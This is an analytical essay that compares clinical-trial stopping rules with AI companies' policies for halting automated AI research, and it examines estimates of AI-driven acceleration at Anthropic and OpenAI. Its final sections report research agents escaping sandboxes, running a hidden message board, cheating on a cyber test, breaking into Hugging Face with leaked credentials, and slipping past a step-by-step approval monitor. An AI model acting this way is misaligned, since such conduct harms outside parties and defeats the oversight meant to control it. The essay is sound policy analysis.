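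The Women's Health Initiative used a more complicated rule because its treatment, oestrogen plus progestin for women past menopause, might prevent some diseases and cause others. The monitoring board had a boundary for breast cancer and a "global index" that combined the main benefits and harms. In May 2002 the z-score for extra breast cancers reached 3.19, past the boundary of 2.32, and the index also indicated overall harm. The trial of 16,608 women ended after an average of 5.2 years of follow-up instead of the planned 8.5. According to the investigators' 2002 report in *JAMA*, for every 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year there were eight more invasive breast cancers, seven more coronary events, eight more strokes and eight more clots in the lungs, but six fewer colorectal cancers and five fewer hip fractures. A separate trial of oestrogen alone continued.

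A loose boundary for harm could let a chance cluster of bad outcomes end the study of a useful drug. This is one reason Ciolino and colleagues recommend looking at benefits and harms together. An unpleasant side effect may be tolerable in a drug that prevents heart attacks, but not in one that does nothing. Sometimes there isn't yet evidence of benefit to consider. A trial of the Alzheimer's drug atabecestat had no formal plan for interim tests of benefit, and signs of serious liver injury led the researchers to stop after enrolling 557 of a planned 1,650 people. They halted the drug immediately but followed the participants for another six months. The researchers still had enough data to find, in the final analysis, that the drug had also worsened cognition within three months of starting treatment.

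### The monitoring committee

In large trials, an independent data monitoring committee usually reviews the results, because a stopping boundary is of little use if the person applying it wants a particular answer. FDA's 2006 guidance describes a committee of at least three people, mostly doctors with relevant expertise, plus at least one statistician. It recommends excluding anyone with a serious financial interest in the outcome, anyone enrolling patients in the trial, and preferably anyone with strong views about the treatment.

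A written charter sets out when the committee will meet, what reports it will receive, who may see the interim results, and how it will handle conflicts of interest. Researchers complete the charter and the statistical plan before the first unblinded analysis (the first to compare the treatments). Otherwise an outsider could not tell whether someone had chosen the procedure to suit the results.

Usually only the committee and the statisticians who prepare its reports can see those comparisons. The sponsor normally receives an "open" report on matters such as enrolment and dropout rates, while the committee gets a "closed" report on how each group is doing. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings regulators and industry together, explains the restriction in a draft guideline that FDA published as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). The draft warns that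 knowing the interim results can change people's behaviour in ways "difficult to predict and impossible to adjust for". Doctors who hear that a drug seems to be failing may enrol different patients or let current ones drop out.

Despite its access, the committee only advises. It can recommend that a trial continue, change or stop, but the sponsor decides. If the committee recommends stopping, it may show the sponsor the main results to inform the decision. The sponsor also usually appoints the members, so although the committee makes its own judgements, an unscrupulous sponsor could try to choose people likely to agree with it.

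The statistical boundary doesn't bind the committee either. Ciolino and colleagues treat boundaries as guides that the committee should consider with everything else it knows, including results from other trials. The ICH draft recommends futility rules that the committee can override, because deciding whether to stop "is usually not an algorithmic process". It also allows flexibility in other adaptations where the statistics permit, but recommends that researchers describe in advance what might justify departing from the plan.

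A monitoring board can influence a company even without the power to decide, as the trial of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine showed. On March 22, 2021, the company announced that the vaccine had been 79% effective against symptomatic disease in a trial of more than 32,000 people, mostly in the United States. The monitoring board objected in a letter to the company and US officials that the announcement relied on outdated results, and that later data put the figure between 69% and 74%. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases made the concern public within a day of the announcement, and two days later AstraZeneca published an updated figure of 76%. The vaccine plainly worked and the final correction was small, but the board was able to challenge the company's favourable account of its own product almost immediately because it had seen the data and did not need AstraZeneca's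 permission to object.

US law requires very few trials to have a data monitoring committee. FDA's regulations require one only for some emergency research in which patients can't give consent, although agencies that fund trials often impose their own requirements. FDA's 2006 guidance remains in effect because its intended replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), is still a draft. The draft keeps the committee's role advisory (King & Spalding, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*, 2024). It also recognises that a committee may need stronger evidence to recommend ending a trial than to report a possible risk to FDA (Tobolowsky, Li and Clissold, *How to Run DMC?*, 2024).

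### The regulator's hold

If the sponsor ignores a serious danger, FDA can impose a clinical hold, which is an order to delay or suspend a study. Under FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, an FDA division director usually makes the decision and can deliver it by telephone. FDA normally tries to resolve the problem with the sponsor first, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk.

The FDA can put a trial on hold without proving that the drug is harmful. It can do so if patients face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", or if the sponsor hasn't supplied enough information to assess the risk. A poor animal study or an unexplained impurity can be enough. If evidence is missing, the trial can't proceed until the sponsor provides it.

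During a hold on an ongoing study, the sponsor can't give the drug to new patients, and current patients are expected to stop taking it unless FDA decides that continuing is safer for them. FDA must explain the hold in writing within 30 days. Once the sponsor has answered every deficiency, FDA has 30 days to review the response, and the study can't resume until FDA gives notice that it may. The sponsor can dispute the decision but can't restart the study in the meantime.

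FDA's power to impose a clinical hold is clearly distinct from its advice. In the Code of Federal Regulations, a provision preceding *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) makes FDA's comments to a sponsor "solely advisory" unless a hold order accompanies them. A sponsor therefore knows which FDA communications it can dispute while continuing its work.

### Trial rules and company rules compared

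The published policies of the leading AI companies address some of the same issues as stopping rules in clinical trials. The table compares these policies with good practice in a large trial on each of the seven parts of a complete halting rule.

| Part | A large clinical trial | AI company policies |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Outcomes that the protocol names and defines | Ability to replace researchers, or the pace of AI progress; no agreed index |
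| The level | A numerical boundary for each look | Double two baselines at Anthropic; five times the 2024 pace at OpenAI; no number for acceleration at Google |
| The standard of proof | An error rate fixed in advance, often with a lower bar for harm | No error rate; Anthropic can act on a forecast |
| What stops | Enrolment, dosing or one treatment; follow-up can continue | "AI development" at Anthropic and "further development" at OpenAI, without clear limits |
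| Who decides | The sponsor, advised by an independent committee; FDA can order a hold | The chief executive, with one other officer at Anthropic |
| What allows a restart | After a hold, FDA's notice that the study may proceed | A decision by the company, in some cases after a safety argument |
| Who checks | A committee with direct access to the results, and a regulator | Outside reviewers of some reports and procedures |

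The companies could easily copy the timetable and the stated error rates. For example, a company could promise to assess its research loop every month and publish how likely its test is to miss a doubling in the pace of progress. It would also need a rule about repeated tests. If a test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and the company can run it five times and rely on whichever result it likes best, that chance rises to 23%, assuming the errors are independent. This is the repeated-looks problem from clinical trials in reverse, because each extra test increases the chance of missing a danger.

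A trial's boundary for harm is a better model for halting AI research than its boundary for benefit. The O'Brien–Fleming method makes early stopping extremely hard because doctors might adopt a useless drug if a trial ended on a lucky result. After a false alarm, an AI company would lose a period of research, and possibly some safety work, but missing a real danger could be much worse. The FDA can go further and impose a hold simply because it lacks information. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts in individual workloads works in much the same way.

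Trial practice also supports the companies' view that a halting rule shouldn't be completely mechanical. But in a trial, the people who may depart from the stopping boundary have no stake in the drug and have seen the results themselves. At Anthropic and OpenAI, executives decide whether to depart from a threshold, and their company may lose money or fall behind if it stops. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is advisory, like a trial's monitoring committee, but its members are OpenAI's own leaders.

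The speed of automated research would make the committee hard to copy. The FDA warns that a committee may have no meaningful influence on a trial that finishes quickly, and suggests building in pauses so that the committee can review results before more patients enrol. A research loop could have similar pauses, perhaps before a new model takes over as the main research agent. The company would then need the committee's review to continue, and no one would have to interrupt thousands of agents already at work.

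Medicine is less open in practice than its rules suggest. *An Investigation of the Shortcomings of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* reviewed 68 published trials that had planned interim analyses and found that 24 of them (35%) did not disclose their stopping boundaries. A stopping rule written in advance helps outsiders only if they can later find out what it was.

### Where the analogy fails

In a trial with a control group, patients on the placebo show what would have happened without the drug, and changes in general medical care affect both groups. Anthropic and OpenAI need to know how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, but neither has an otherwise identical company without the agents to compare itself with. They can run experiments on individual tasks, but for the overall pace they have to compare with the past. Medical researchers do something similar in trials without a control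 group, by comparing patients with historical rates. Ciolino and colleagues warn that this can mislead when the condition itself is changing over time, as AI research certainly is.

A trial also has a planned end. The spending functions depend on the fraction of the information that has arrived, which can't be calculated for a research loop because it has no total. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* describes a method without a fixed end, which Abraham Wald published in 1945 and manufacturers used for quality control during the Second World War. Testing continues until the evidence favours one conclusion. That may never happen, which may be why the method did not catch on in trials.

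A company could spread a 5% total chance of a false halt over an unlimited future by using half of what remains each year: 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on. By the fifth year it would have only 0.16% to use, so it would need far stronger evidence to halt just as its models became more capable. It would make more sense to accept a 5% chance of a false halt every year. If the years were independent, this would give a 40% chance of at least one false halt over ten years, which is probably acceptable if each halt is short.

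Bassler and colleagues could detect exaggerated results because other researchers had studied the same treatments to completion. Nobody can rerun a company's transition to automated research with new participants to see whether the first result was typical. The company can measure again after a halt, but the bias that Bassler and colleagues found can then mislead it. An unusually alarming measurement is likely to be followed by a milder one even if nothing has changed, so a lower reading alone should not justify a restart.

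The most fundamental difference is that AI systems, unlike drugs, can interfere with their own evaluation. Research agents write evaluation code, run experiments and summarise the results, and a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently. Clinical trials limit people's influence on the outcome by withholding information from them. Patients often don't know which treatment they are taking, and specialists who judge whether a patient had a heart attack usually don't either. The ICH draft suggests putting details of some decision rules in a confidential appendix so that people involved in the trial can't work out the interim results.

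An AI company could similarly have people or separate systems analyse the measurements that would trigger a halt, and keep its agents away from that data. But its models learn from public text, so they may be able to prepare for a fully published test. Keeping the test secret protects against this but makes it harder for outsiders to know that the company applied it. Trials address this by giving the confidential details to a committee and a regulator. A company with neither must either let its models read the rule or give up outside checks.

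## Measuring whether a trigger has been reached

Researchers can only estimate indirectly whether AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, because there is no identical company working without agents to compare it with. During 2026, they gave models test tasks, asked staff how much AI helped them, and plotted the abilities of successive models over time. Their estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 times to 12 times, and much of that spread arose because they used "speedup" to mean different things.

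### Anthropic's estimate in August 2026

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had considerably sped up its own research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The financial news service Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence in this assessment because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to "saturate". A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that a better model can hardly score higher. Such a test can still show that a model has passed a given level, but it can't measure how fast models are improving, because scores barely rise even when progress is rapid.

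Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This seems right, because no method available in 2026 could distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a reader of the public version could easily have thought the threshold was further away.

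### Why task tests run out

METR's best-known measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR therefore needs people to attempt each task first. As models improve, the tasks have to get longer, and no person succeeded at some of them, so METR had to estimate the human time. The November finding by Kinniment and colleagues that research abilities are getting harder to measure came from tests of public models, and the companies' internal models are more capable.

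Equal increases in time horizon can also represent unequal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of the time they take people increases. Fithian dropped this assumption and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who treated them as equal progress could see an acceleration while models crossed the easier range and a slowdown afterwards, even though the underlying pace had not changed.

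Even so, the trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), added the uncertainty in the human times to METR's calculation. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These results mildly support a progress-rate trigger, which depends on the trend, but weaken the case for a capability trigger set at a particular horizon. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had found stronger people to attempt the harder tasks, which might bias the trend.

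A controlled experiment would avoid most of these problems. METR ran one in early 2025, in which software developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. They took 19% longer with AI and overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points. By February 2026, METR no longer trusted the data from its follow-up experiment (METR, 2026). More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, a problem that grows as AI becomes more useful. Their refusal probably removed many of the people whom AI helped most. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour also changed who volunteered, and METR could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

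### Asking the staff

Surveys are cheap and can cover work that no benchmark includes. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked about speed and value separately. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard much faster, but the gain in value is small if the project hardly needed one. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on which of three questions METR used to measure value.

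One of those questions also asked about other years. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged AI's effect in the 2025 experiment.

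Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains. In July, METR (2026) cited an estimated gain of around fourfold from the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks. By October, according to Brinsa, staff were saying that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. That average came from emoji votes in informal Slack polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

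In smaller surveys, a single answer can noticeably change the result. Four of 18 Anthropic respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of work on the software around it, so each respondent accounted for nearly 6% of the result. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, relied on an earlier staff survey. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in that survey as a "no". METR recommends asking managers about the value their teams produce, since managers may be less biased than people judging their own work.

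Records of output avoid the problem of faulty self-assessment, but they can overstate progress if code becomes worse or longer. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put this figure into several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. If agents needed twice as many lines for the same job, the eightfold increase would really be fourfold. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

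### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure the pace is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work from August 12 to October 29. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on training, computing power, headcount and AI use. It did not test the unreleased models and had not asked to, so it relied on Anthropic's scores. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

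METR's team concluded, though not unanimously, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. This range is a judgement based on benchmark results and evidence that Anthropic did not allow METR to publish, not a confidence interval, as Mowshowitz (2026) labels it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

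The main public evidence is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so researchers can compare models that took different tests and add harder tests as the old ones saturate. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, counts 37 benchmarks in Epoch's index and thinks Anthropic's probably contains more coding and agent tasks.

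To get a rate of progress, METR placed each model's score on a timeline. For models that Anthropic never released, the date was the day most employees got access. METR then compared the slope of the scores after October 2025 with the slope before it. According to dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, the later trend was about 29 points a year. METR's ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier trend of about 15:

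29 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 15.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. It also leaves out the choice of scale. An index has no natural unit, so whether the step from 150 to 160 is as large as the step from 140 to 150 depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. METR tried several such assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, and got ratios from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9.

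The choice of models matters nearly as much. Mowshowitz says the estimate rose from at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later card, and then to 1.9 once METR had added the newest internal models. He concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that the internal models rule out a jump alone, but that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. The distinction matters for a halting rule because a one-off jump would be over by the time anyone had measured it, while a steeper slope would continue.

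When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR said the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, Anthropic's old pace was probably faster than it looked, and the acceleration smaller.

### How much of it was due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably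 the biggest factor.

nostalgebraist proposed a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. The slope of the leading edge of Epoch's index had already doubled once, in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in writing before answering, a skill they learn through large-scale reinforcement learning. That acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's slope stayed the same until late 2025 and then roughly doubled too. Each company had one doubling, and coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's. Anthropic's acceleration may therefore have been the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving about a year later.

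This explanation fits the public data well. It would account for the lower ratio when other developers' models are included, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives it some support. Epoch fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted results it had held back. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, which it attributed to reasoning models. METR may well have had good grounds for favoring AI assistance as the cause, since it saw training data that nostalgebraist did not. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, so outsiders cannot judge between the two explanations.

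The share due to AI affects whether Anthropic has met its threshold. Version 3.4 of its policy requires progress to be twice as fast as two baselines: the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and the pace Anthropic would expect now without AI's help. Suppose the old pace is 1, the new pace is 2, and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would then be running at

1 + 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 1.2,

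and AI has multiplied the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.67. On METR's central figures, therefore, progress is twice as fast as it was but not twice as fast as it would be without AI. If AI's share stayed at 80%, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old pace to satisfy both baselines.

The policy calls for a baseline set at the fastest extended pace, but METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, may also not have been the fastest. METR lists the possibility that the historical period was unusually slow as one reason its estimate could be too high. But the estimate would be too low if automation was closer than it appeared.

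### OpenAI's loss curve

A different measure, log-perplexity, produced a much larger number. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI code that had been kept out of the training data. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text. Its logarithm is the pretraining loss that Pachocki proposed as a basis for limits.

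*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to log-perplexity. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to about 14% a year.

This does not mean that OpenAI's models were improving seven times as fast in general. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation. OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply everything it had learned in the meantime and use computing power that had kept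 growing. gw does not insist on this explanation, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat". If it is correct, the steep line mostly reflects a delayed catch-up, and a longer baseline that averaged over the stall would show a smaller change.

The capability indices did not show the same break. On December 5, METR tentatively suggested that models may differ in how well they use long outputs (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Loss measures how well a model predicts one piece of text at a time, whereas a benchmark usually lets it write out long reasoning before it answers. A company could therefore make a model much better at prediction with little effect on its benchmark scores. Benchmark scores can also improve without a change in pretraining loss, because reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes, does not affect that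 loss.

The disagreement could decide whether OpenAI has crossed its own threshold. Its lagging indicator for fully automated research is five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months, but its framework does not specify how to measure that pace. If loss were the measure, a slope 7.1 times as steep since February would appear to meet the required pace, though OpenAI would still have to show that a model was causing it. There would have been no acceleration if the ECI were the measure.

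### From faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic's staff can feel that they are working 12 times as fast as before while the company's models improve only twice as fast. People are most likely to notice the tasks that AI has sped up, but those tasks may not have been limiting the project's progress. An experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up still has to wait for computing power, and its result may be useless.

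In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how the two figures relate. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Overall progress comes from computing power and better algorithms. In Anthropic's example of ninefold yearly growth, doubling overall progress without extra computing power required algorithmic gains at three times the usual pace. Cotra allows for two to three times the usual pace.

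She then assumes that algorithmic research depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, using a simple form that economists call a Cobb–Douglas function:

pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment computing).

If the computing for experiments is no greater than it would otherwise have been, the pace of research grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range of two to three times the pace therefore requires four to nine times the labour. She raises her estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

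The same model can turn a reported gain in labour into an overall pace. With computing power and algorithms contributing equally, as in Anthropic's example, and before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find,

overall pace = (1 + √labour gain) ÷ 2.

| Reported gain | Size | Implied pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Value of work, METR survey | 1.4 to 2 times | 1.1 to 1.2 times |
| Speed of work, METR survey | 3 times | 1.4 times |
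| Anthropic's estimate for Mythos Preview | 4 times | 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | 12 times | 2.2 times |

As Cotra observes, the 12-fold reports and METR's estimate of two are compatible on this model. The agreement is encouraging but weak, because it depends on the assumed square root and on the staff's reports being accurate. If the true gain was sixfold, the implied pace is 1.7, and the threshold is still some way off.

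People who report a productivity gain may also mean something different from the gain being modelled. In the formula, a gain of four means that AI is as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including thinking, writing and meetings, without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this serial labour acceleration and considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing a fourfold gain of this kind. Someone who reports working four times as fast may be thinking only of the tasks they now give to Claude.

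### One estimate, three rules

Suppose a company had promised to halt automated research when AI progress reached twice its earlier pace, and had only METR's estimate to go on. The best guess is 2, and anything from 1.3 to 3 is plausible. The company could have adopted any of three rules:

- **Halt if the best estimate reaches 2.** It has, so research stops.
- **Halt only if the whole range lies above 2.** The lower end is 1.3, so research continues.
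- **Continue only if the whole range lies below 2.** The upper end is 3, so research stops.

If the company used METR's index estimate instead, the first rule would give the opposite answer.

| Evidence | Halt if the best estimate reaches 2 | Halt only if the whole range is above 2 | Continue only if the whole range is below 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement: 2 (1.3 to 3) | Halt | Continue | Halt |
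| METR's index estimate: 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Continue | Continue | Halt |

The standard of proof can matter more than the threshold. In METR's overall judgement, the lower end of the range is 65% of the best estimate and the upper end is 150% of it. If measurement became no more precise, the second rule would not require a halt until the best estimate reached about 3.1 (2 ÷ 0.65), when the lower end would reach 2. The third would require a halt at about 1.3 (2 ÷ 1.5), when the upper end would reach 2. A company that announced a threshold of 2 without specifying the standard of proof could therefore stop at either point.

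The rules also give companies different incentives to measure well. If a halt requires the whole range to lie above 2, a company that wants to continue benefits from poor evidence, because saturated tests and small surveys widen the range. If continuing requires the whole range to lie below 2, it has good reason to pay for better tests and to let outsiders see the results.

Anthropic's policy does not specify which of these rules applies, or how confident the company must be in a forecast. This may explain much of the disagreement over the August report. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, so under the first rule it could say that it had not reached the threshold. METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by July 15, which would have been enough reason to stop under the third rule.

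## What companies did when a condition was met

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI repeatedly suspended parts of its most advanced training and research, mostly because its agents had broken out of their test environments. In November, Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, but it announced no halt. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement did not trigger its suspensions, so none of these cases was a halt ordered because research had become too automated.

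### A restart that came too early

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Their agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that in many cases had no internet access and no channel to other agents. But the agents could reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note there on May 12 asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents began using the service as a message board. By May 26 an agent had found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory, and a month later agents had administrator access to the service.

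An internal team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the problem in July did not know about the message board. They opened a security incident on July 5, a day after heavy agent traffic brought Artifactory down. The security team closed one known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. By July 8 the agents had found another route to the internet and set up a new board.

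OpenAI had fixed the fault it knew about without finding out what the agents had been doing. If the restart condition had also required the company to explain the unusual traffic, it might have found the message board, and the delay would have been small compared with what followed.

On July 10 an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face login credentials exposed online and shared them with the other agents. A day later agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. METR (2026), which investigated the incident with Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

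The agents were trying to pass ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Most agents already had the right answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read the test's public code and believed they also had to prove they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores. One agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but that the goal was still to get the solution.

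Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs that day. OpenAI connected the alert to the break-in on July 20.

OpenAI then suspended the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code and reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time. It also quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its largest training runs. The company attributed the suspension to the incident, not to any threshold in its Preparedness Framework, and did not say who had ordered it.

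### Astra and the two-week pause

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model that had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

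This time a written rule applied. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused Astra work that did not yet meet its new security controls and allowed work that did. It acted before it had established that Astra was Critical, so it treated its uncertainty as a reason to stop. As it moved paused work into more secure environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment research, which reduced one of the main drawbacks of a halt.

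On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, and said rapid progress in its internal research had made the work more urgent.

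The dates suggest that the incident mattered more than OpenAI's conclusion about Astra. If the two weeks were over by August 18, the pause began no later than August 4, before OpenAI reached that conclusion, though early test results may already have worried the company. But OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

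Neither cause was the self-improvement threshold, which concerns a model's effect on AI research. OpenAI interrupted part of its research loop because of what the models might do to computer networks. It mentioned the speed of its research but did not claim that a model had reached High or Critical for self-improvement.

OpenAI's August pause was its first to hold up the training of models meant for release. Fortune called it the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns, but that depends on whether development includes internal use. In July, OpenAI had described pausing the internal use of a model built to work for long periods. The model could learn the blind spots of a system that approved its actions one at a time, then reach a forbidden result through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI then rebuilt its safeguards to monitor whole sequences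 of actions and wrote new tests based on the incidents.

### What the August pause left running

OpenAI stressed in *Pacing our model development* that its slowdown was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Liu (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a Chinese-language article, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release a new model soon and wrote that the slowdown would affect later releases.

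OpenAI set a separate condition for restarting the largest run. It would first use smaller training runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It did not say how it would measure that evidence or how much it would need, so only OpenAI could determine when it had enough.

Some commenters quoted by Liu complained that outsiders could not tell what phrases such as "completed security hardening" involved. Others suspected that a company could use a safety pause as a respectable excuse for a training run that was going badly. The incident was certainly real, because Hugging Face had reported it first and METR had examined the agents' records. The length and scope of the pause are much harder to confirm, since the public evidence for them comes from OpenAI.

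OpenAI had reasons to keep going. In the second quarter its revenue grew 18%, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion over the same three months. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had incurred "great cost and delays to frontier research". The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* doubted that the slowdown would survive such commercial pressure. The pressure is also an argument against the theory that the slowdown was an excuse, since a company in that position would not choose a delay lightly. But it does not refute the theory, because a failed run would be embarrassing too.

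Anthropic did not follow with a pause of its own. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company maintained that its guardrails prevented the misaligned behaviour that might call for one. There was reason to doubt this at the time. Liu notes that Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in July in which its models broke into other systems during safety tests, and that the UK AI Security Institute had reported in early August that both companies' newest models had taken unauthorised actions on the internet.

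### The 30-minute rule

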